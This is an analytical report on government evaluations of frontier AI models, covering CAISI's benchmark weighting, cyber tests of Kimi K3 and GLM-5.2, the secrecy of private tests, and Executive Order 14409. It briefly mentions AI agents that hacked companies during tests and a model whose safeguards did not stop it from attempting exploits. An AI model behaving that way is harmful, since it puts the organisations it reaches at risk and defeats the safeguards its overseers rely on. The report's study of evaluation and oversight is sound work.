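CAISI gave each of the five domains equal weight, and each benchmark equal weight within its domain, so that a benchmark with hundreds of tasks would not dominate the combined score. If we consider only the nine benchmarks in the table, CTF-Archive-Diamond counts for 20% of the total because it is the only cyber test, while each of the three mathematics tests counts for 6.7%. CTF-Archive-Diamond has 285 hacking puzzles and OTIS-AIME has only 30 problems, so one OTIS-AIME problem counts about three times as much as one hacking puzzle.

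These weights reflect a judgement about what matters. An agency worried mostly about cyberattacks might give hacking more weight than school mathematics, on which all four models scored at least 90%. CAISI partly dealt with this in July by publishing a separate combined score for cyber ability.

A simple calculation with percentages shows how much the choice of tests and weights can change a comparison. It isn't CAISI's method, but anyone can reproduce it from the table:

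| How to average the nine results | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every benchmark equal | 86.6% | 72.1% | 14.4 points |
| Every domain equal | 83.1% | 63.1% | 20.0 points |
| Every domain equal, without ARC-AGI-2 | 84.1% | 67.3% | 16.8 points |
| Every domain equal, without either held-out test | 84.5% | 71.1% | 13.4 points |

GPT-5.5 leads in every row, so the weights affect the size of its lead but not its first place. Only two of the nine benchmarks are held-out tests, whose tasks outsiders can't inspect, but they account for about a third of the 20-point gap.

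CAISI changed its suite soon afterwards. Its July report on GLM-5.2 added ExploitBench and left out ARC-AGI-2, the only test of abstract reasoning. If CAISI kept the same weighting rule, each of the four remaining domains rose from 20% to 25% of the total weight, and the weight on held-out tests, among the nine benchmarks in its table, fell from 30% to 12.5%. Any change in the estimated lag from May to July could therefore be partly due to the new suite. An evaluator can measure this effect by refitting the old models on the new suite and publishing both sets of scores.

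### Kimi K3: one public test and one private simulation

In the joint British and American assessment of Kimi K3 in July 2026, the combined cyber score came from only one test, the public benchmark ExploitBench, which has 41 tasks. Moonshot AI, the Chinese company that made the model, had not yet released its weights, and NIST explained that the two institutes ran only a selection of their cyber tests because of the way the model was hosted. NIST warned that the score's interval was wider than those of other models.

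Kimi K3 scored 32.2% on ExploitBench, compared with 24.4% for GLM-5.2 and an average of 76.2% for the leading American models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Kimi K3 never ran its own code on the target, while the leading models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

Even a wide interval can leave out some of the uncertainty. ExploitBench can't show whether Kimi K3 is unusually good or bad at finding flaws or moving through a network. The margin for ExploitBench may also be too small. CAISI's GLM-5.2 report gave the model a score of 21.4 ± 0.9%. A pass-or-fail test with 41 tasks would have a standard error of about 6 points at that score, and partial credit is unlikely to reduce it to 0.9. The small margin probably either covers only performance on these exact flaws or comes from treating the 16 goals for each flaw as separate evidence.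 GLM-5.2 then scored 3 points higher in the joint assessment the same month, so differences in how evaluators run the test may change the score by more than the published margin.

The institutes also ran The Last Ones and reported the result separately from the combined score. Putting it on the same scale would be difficult because IRT normally assumes that results on different tasks are independent once ability is accounted for. In a 32-step attack, an agent that fails step 17 may never attempt step 18.

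| Result | Leading American models | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 76.2% | 32.2% | 24.4% |
| Average step reached in The Last Ones, out of 32 | 28.5 | 17 | 11 |

Both tests ranked the models in the same order. This agreement is better evidence than either result alone, because the tests measure different skills and one of them is private. Contamination of ExploitBench is therefore unlikely to explain the whole ranking.

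Kimi K3 also completed the entire network attack in one of ten attempts, an unexpected result given that it failed to run its own code on any ExploitBench flaw. With so few attempts, its true completion rate could be anywhere from 0.3% to 45%. The best American models succeeded six or seven times out of ten. AISI planned to give Kimi K3 the same narrow cyber tasks and simulations as other open-weight models once Moonshot released the weights, which would allow a score based on far more than 41 tasks.

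## Checking results from tests that are not published

CAISI based its conclusion that DeepSeek V4 Pro was well behind the best American models partly on two tests whose tasks aren't public, so DeepSeek can't examine them for faults. Z.ai, another Chinese company, was soon in the same position. It described the coding ability of its GLM-5.2 as roughly between that of Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. CAISI replied in July 2026 that GLM-5.2 had done significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on an unreleased software engineering test that CAISI had written itself.

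One of the two unpublished tests in the DeepSeek evaluation is more open to outside checking than the other. The ARC Prize Foundation supplies the semi-private set of ARC-AGI-2, so it could check that result, although CAISI averages the task scores differently from the foundation's official method. For the PortBench result, the public has to rely on CAISI's own report.

### The case for openness

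Outsiders find mistakes that a test's makers miss. Three engineers reviewed every task in SWE-bench Verified before its release, yet users and a later audit found serious faults in it. A private test written with the same care probably has similar faults, and far fewer people can notice them.

Publishing a test's tasks also lets a developer whose model scored poorly dispute the result. DeepSeek has a stronger motive than anyone to find a task that PortBench scores wrongly. If it could see the tasks, it could object to specific ones. Its objections would be self-interested, but CAISI could respond to each one, and readers could judge the exchange.

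The government has interests too. CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, whose secretary used its first DeepSeek evaluation to declare that American AI dominates. In a letter published by his office in *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026), Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, praises CAISI for showing publicly how Chinese models compare with American ones and presents its research as a way to maintain American leadership. None of this is evidence that CAISI has skewed a score, but a reader in Beijing or Brussels could reasonably want more than its word that the results are sound. American companies could also benefit from pressure on CAISI. Some critics told the Associated Press that the centre's findings could be "altered or muted" to please the technology industry, according to ABC News.

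Jake Taylor, who set up the US centre and now runs the company Axiomatic AI, calls for safety benchmarks that are "public and interpretable" (Taylor 2026, *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*). He contrasts the alarm over AI agents that hacked companies during tests with an OpenAI system's new mathematical results, which came with proofs that others could check.

A benchmark score is harder to check than a proof. If CAISI published all its tasks, outsiders could check the questions and the marking, but only partly the scores. CAISI measured the capabilities of Anthropic's and OpenAI's models with some of their safeguards switched off, and the public can't get those versions. A university that reran the tests might get lower scores just because the public version refused to answer.

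### The case for secrecy

Published tests become less reliable over time, as SWE-bench Verified did. This is a bigger problem for tests of safeguards, because a leak makes a model look safer than it is. CAISI's private test of cyber safeguards has only 30 malicious requests. If CAISI published them, a developer could train its model to refuse those 30 and get a perfect score, while the model still helped with other malicious requests.

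Some tasks are dangerous to publish. To mark a question about making a pathogen more infectious, experts have to write down what a correct answer contains, and that rubric is close to a set of instructions. A simulated company network published with its solution would teach people how to break into real ones. Attackers can also learn from a published test what the government can and can't detect, as even critics of American secrecy accept.

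Results can be sensitive as well. The British and American institutes reported in July that Kimi K3 had outperformed the previous month's most cyber-capable open-weight model, and that its safeguards had not stopped it from trying to develop exploits. That is useful to criminals choosing a model, but also to the companies they might attack, and criminals can try the model themselves once its weights are out. The argument for withholding a result is stronger before a model's release, when publication could alert attackers to an ability that defenders haven't had time to prepare for.

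There are strong reasons to keep dangerous tasks and tasks still in use secret, but much weaker reasons to withhold the scoring method, the settings and the results of released models. An evaluator that withholds all of these needs a separate reason for each.

### What CAISI's advance commitment settles

CAISI defended the DeepSeek evaluation mainly by saying that it had committed to its overall suite beforehand and so "did not select benchmarks on the basis of results". Such a commitment would rule out a serious form of bias. Suppose two models are equally good overall, but the gap between them varies from test to test with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. If an evaluator runs 20 tests and reports the nine most favourable to one model, that model will appear about 4 points ahead on average. If the evaluator chooses the nine in advance, the expected gap is zero.

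The commitment doesn't show that the nine tests were a fair choice. CAISI had already tested earlier DeepSeek models, so it could have guessed which kinds of tasks would be hard for the new one. There is no sign that it chose tests for that reason, but an evaluator can honestly commit in advance to an unbalanced set of tests. The commitment also doesn't show whether PortBench's tasks are sound or its scoring is right.

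Results can also influence which scores an evaluator emphasises. CAISI charted DeepSeek's chosen benchmarks beside others from CAISI's own suite, and described the second group in the caption as tests on which V4 "lags behind U.S. models". The full table in the same report includes tests on which V4 did well, so CAISI hid nothing. But a reader who looked only at the chart would get a harsher impression of V4 than the whole suite supports.

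Outsiders can't confirm that the commitment happened, because CAISI didn't point to a dated public record of the suite, although one would have been easy to make.

### Partial remedies

An evaluator can make a secret test easier to trust without publishing it immediately. The methods for doing this prove different things, and most work better together.

#### Published methods and sample tasks

When an evaluator describes its method, outsiders can question choices that affect the score. In its GLM-5.2 report, for example, CAISI disclosed that it had run the mathematics tests with a prompt from Z.ai, and that scores were 5–10% lower without it. Readers can then ask whether other developers' models got similar help.

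CAISI has published less about PortBench. In May it said it planned to release an in-depth description. In July it still described the test in two sentences, where it gave the score as the "maximum percentage of hidden test cases" that the model's program passed. "Maximum" suggests that a model gets credit for its best version, but CAISI didn't say how many versions a model could submit. If there were no limit, the test would favour a model that tries many different solutions.

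Sample tasks show what kind of work a test involves, but they are weak evidence about the hidden tasks, especially if the evaluator picks its best ones to show. Even a random sample can miss faults. OpenAI found serious faults in about 82 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, and a random sample of ten tasks would have had about a one in six chance of including none of them. Reviewers might also fail to recognise a fault in a task they were shown.

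#### A hash released in advance

Hashing, which can hide the answers to a test, can also prove that a test existed on a certain date. The evaluator would take four steps:

1. Put the tasks, answers, scoring code, weights and model settings into one file.
2. Add a long random number, so that nobody can confirm a guess about the contents by hashing it.
3. Publish the file's hash before testing the model.
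4. Later, give the file to the public or to a trusted inspector, who calculates the hash again and compares the two.

If the hashes match, nobody has changed a task or a weight since the evaluator published the first hash. Publishing one would have let others eventually check CAISI's statement about its suite. The evaluator can also hash each task separately and publish a single hash of the list of hashes. It can then reveal one disputed task and prove that it belonged to the original test, while keeping the others secret.

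A hash proves nothing until someone opens the file. Even then, it doesn't prove that the test is good, that the evaluator ran it, or that the evaluator reported the score it got. An evaluator could also publish hashes of five different suites and later open only the one with convenient results, so it should number its hashes and account for all of them.

#### A second institute

If a second institute runs the same private test and gets a similar score, a mistake in the first institute's set-up becomes less likely. The agreement is weak evidence unless the institutes work separately. Two institutes jointly assessed Kimi K3, but NIST presented one set of results without saying which institute had run what. A joint assessment like this is better than a single institute checking its own work, but it isn't a replication.

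Two institutes that use the same test can also repeat the same error. If the answer key is wrong, both will mark the same correct answers as failures. Different tests of the same skill are a better way to catch such errors. For example, GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 on both UK AISI's own cyber tasks and CAISI's suite. If the results of different tests disagree, however, it is harder to tell which test is at fault.

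Sharing a private test widely makes it harder to keep secret. If each of the ten members of the international network had a 2% chance of leaking a test in a given year, the chance of at least one leak would be about 18%. Even if the test stayed secret, a critic in China might not accept the British government's agreement as independent confirmation of an American result.

#### Independent assessors

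An outside assessor can read the tasks, inspect the logs and regrade a sample of answers. If the assessor checks 100 randomly chosen results and finds no scoring errors, the true error rate is probably below 3%. This works for tests that can never be published, if the assessor has the necessary clearance. Everyone else has to trust the assessor, so it matters who chooses and pays them.

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes an independent body to accredit and fund assessors, so that they wouldn't depend on the developers they judge. At the moment, companies often do both. The same problem arises when assessors review a government evaluator's work. An assessor that relies on CAISI for its next contract has a reason to review PortBench leniently.

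#### Release after retirement

An evaluator can publish a private test after replacing it. Researchers can then look for faulty tasks and recalculate old scores from the logs. This check is useful, but by then officials may have acted on the scores and developers may have withdrawn some of the models. The evaluator should also promise the release in advance, because otherwise it may publish only its good tests.

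PortBench is a good candidate for release once CAISI stops using it. Rewriting a command-line program in another language isn't dangerous, so the main reason to hide the tasks is contamination, which won't matter after the test is retired. CAISI could release the private tasks in its version of CVE-Bench sooner, because it listed that test as historical in July, but it would first have to check that they wouldn't help an attacker.

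#### A sealed exam

In a sealed exam, the evaluator writes new tasks, publishes their hash and the rules, and asks developers to fix the model versions they are entering. It tests all the models over a short period, then publishes the tasks, answers, code and logs.

For harmless subjects, an evaluator can answer most of the objections by keeping the tasks secret until developers have finalized their entries, then publishing them after the exam. No model can have trained on the tasks beforehand, and anyone can later find mistakes and recalculate the ranking. An agent could still look things up during the test, so the evaluator has to control internet access.

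Each exam can be used only once, so this method takes a lot of work. At the 11 hours per problem that Meta reported for its GIM benchmark, 200 new problems would take about 2,200 hours. Results are also hard to compare between years, because a new exam may be harder than the last. To compare both generations on the same tasks, the evaluator can give the new exam to last year's models while they are still available. A sealed exam is unsuitable for a weapons test that must stay secret afterwards. For that kind of test, the best available combination is probably a published hash and an assessor with a security clearance.

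### Executive Order 14409

In June 2026 the American government moved towards more secrecy. Executive Order 14409, as printed in the Federal Register, gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to create a classified process for measuring what AI models can do in cyberattacks and cyberdefence. They also had to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which models have reached it, after consulting other officials. NIST, the parent of CAISI, is only one of the bodies the three agencies must consult.

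The order also called for a voluntary framework under which developers would show such models to the government before release. Stanciuc's *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (2026) reported that, according to a White House official, the framework was finished on time. On 4 August, staff went over it with companies. Axios's *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would get the details, so researchers and allied governments did not know what it contained.

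The order classifies the tests but not the framework, as Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) pointed out. The different parts of the system therefore have different degrees of secrecy:

| Part of the system | Status | Who learns about it |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber tests | Classified | Cleared officials |
| Threshold for a covered model | Classified | Also developers and researchers, "as appropriate" |
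| Assessments under the process | No duty to publish | Developers and researchers, "as appropriate" |
| Voluntary framework | Unclassified under the order, but unpublished | Companies taking part |
| Choice of trusted partners for early access | Unpublished | Officials and the developers who help choose |

The press has reported some of the framework's contents. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the framework covers closed models with "state-of-the-art" capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either condition, and that it excludes open models. During the review, the models would be kept in high-security environments, with detailed logs of who used them. Officials encouraged companies to submit versions close to the ones they planned to release. That should make the tests more relevant, but it leaves less time to fix any problems found.

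The classified process excludes open models, so it covers the models about which the public has the least independent evidence. Outsiders can test open-weight models themselves, which gives them some check on a government's claims, but they have much less access to an unreleased closed model.

Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that even before the order, NIST's agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about testing. The order introduced a role for an intelligence agency and formal classification of the tests.

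### The critics and the security case

Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, accepts that classifying the tests keeps adversaries from working out which exploits the government can detect. But she objects that almost nobody outside the process can find out how it works. The order doesn't require an unclassified summary for Congress and gives no role to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes. Smaller companies and researchers can't learn how officials set the threshold or whether they apply it consistently. Even security staff at companies that run critical infrastructure may not know which models have crossed it.

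Hickok compares this with drug approval and vehicle safety, where regulators publish at least some of their criteria and keep records that courts or experts can review later. The comparison works well for criteria and records but less well for test content. Designing a car to pass a published crash test usually makes it safer in that kind of crash, but training a model on published test questions may change only its score.

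The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director helps set the standard and also decides which models meet it, with no qualified outsider to catch errors. Such errors could easily occur near the threshold. If a test has 100 tasks and the threshold is 60%, a model with a true success rate of 55% would still reach it about 18% of the time by chance. An outside assessor could at least ask whether the agency had allowed for this.

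The federation wants the Department of Defense to appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory or Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, to assess the standards without declassifying the tests. These centres already have secure facilities, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on AI developers for money. The agencies would still make the final decision. The federation also wants NIST to publish criteria for choosing the trusted partners that get early access to models.

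This would address developers' conflicts of interest better than the government's. The NSA is part of the Defense Department, which would appoint the assessors and already pays them. The check would be more convincing if some of the assessors also reported to Congress. The extra step also takes time, but the assessors could examine the tests before a model arrives, so it would use little of the 30-day review.

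Defenders of the order can make a good case for most of the classification. If developers knew the exact threshold, one that wanted to avoid the review could keep its model's test results just below it. A foreign intelligence service would learn from details of the tests which attacks American agencies understand. Developers may also be more willing to lend an unreleased model to an agency used to keeping secrets. One drawback is that secret information about many models ends up in one place, and the Congressional Research Service warns that sensitive model details in federal systems could attract attackers.

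None of this explains why the framework itself has to be secret. Rules about how long a review lasts or how a company can request one wouldn't help anyone hack a bank. Chris McGuire, a China and technology specialist at the Council on Foreign Relations, called the decision "baffling" in an interview with Fortune (2026). Secrecy also gives an advantage to companies that know what the framework says. Fortune (2026) reported two days later that much of the industry doesn't know which models it covers.

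The White House has argued that some tests could contain classified information, which is a reason to withhold them. It added that even if tests are unclassified, that doesn't mean officials will "broadcast them to everyone", according to TechRadar. This second statement describes a policy without giving a reason for it.

Attempts to obtain the framework have mostly failed. Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026) describes the nonprofit's 1 September lawsuit seeking the framework, the names of participating companies and the legal authority behind it. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) shows that the government soon released 132 pages with nearly everything of substance blacked out. The two sides reached an agreement that month, but the administration later refused to hand over key documents,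 according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

The Next Web reported on a letter whose signatories argued that the government has a responsibility to share how it reviews frontier models. *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reports that two Democratic senators asked in October how much the industry had influenced the AI framework.

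### Did the American centre stop publishing?

A separate dispute concerns CAISI's own reports. On 9 June, a week after the president signed the order, the Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed sources, that officials had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while the government implemented the order. According to Gizmodo's summary of the story, *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, the instruction came amid concern that advanced models could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and CAISI would continue to test models internally. The White House spokeswoman replied only that many agencies contributed to the president's AI agenda. Budd's letter of 30 June asked the administration to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible".

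CAISI then published two assessments in July. The GLM-5.2 report is dated 8 July on its cover, but NIST released it on 17 July, and it includes a share valuation from that day. The joint assessment of Kimi K3 followed on 23 July, and NIST updated it on 12 August. So if the pause began in June, it either had exceptions or ended within weeks.

Both July reports were about Chinese models that the public could already use, and American models appeared only for comparison. The instruction may have been aimed at reviews of unreleased American models, which would have allowed both reports. But this is a guess, because the administration hasn't published the instruction.

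By August, members of Congress were asking why the reports had stopped. On 8 November the Associated Press wrote that CAISSI "has stopped publishing its research" and that officials had recently asked its staff to report informally to a White House office. Some people hoped this arrangement would bring the centre more influence and money.

The Associated Press's wording is too broad if it includes guidance on methods, because NIST released CAISSI's draft on uplift studies on 24 November and invited comments until 22 February. The evidence suggests that reports on particular models stopped after the July assessments, while work on testing methods continued to appear. This matters for public accountability because guidance explains how an evaluator should test a model but doesn't reveal what the evaluator found.

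### What the UK publishes

UK AISI also keeps many of its tasks secret, but it has continued to publish findings about leading American models, including Claude Mythos 5.2 in December 2026. If the Associated Press's account is right, CAISI published nothing comparable about an American model that autumn.

The British institute also gives away many of its tools, including Inspect, and still issues technical guidance. In October, Daws (2026) reported on one such document in *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps*.

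UK AISI's most useful disclosure may be its report on the July 2026 incident. It named the models, gave the number of runs and admitted its mistakes without publishing the simulations. Other evaluators could learn from those mistakes, and readers had a reason to treat scores from those runs with caution.

This openness about results and failures doesn't let outsiders check a private score. They can't download The Last Ones, for example, to see whether one of its 32 steps is broken. UK AISI could apply several of the remedies above with little effort, starting with a hash of each simulation before it tests a new model. In their joint work, the British and American institutes could also run the same simulation separately, each publishing its own figures before seeing the other's.
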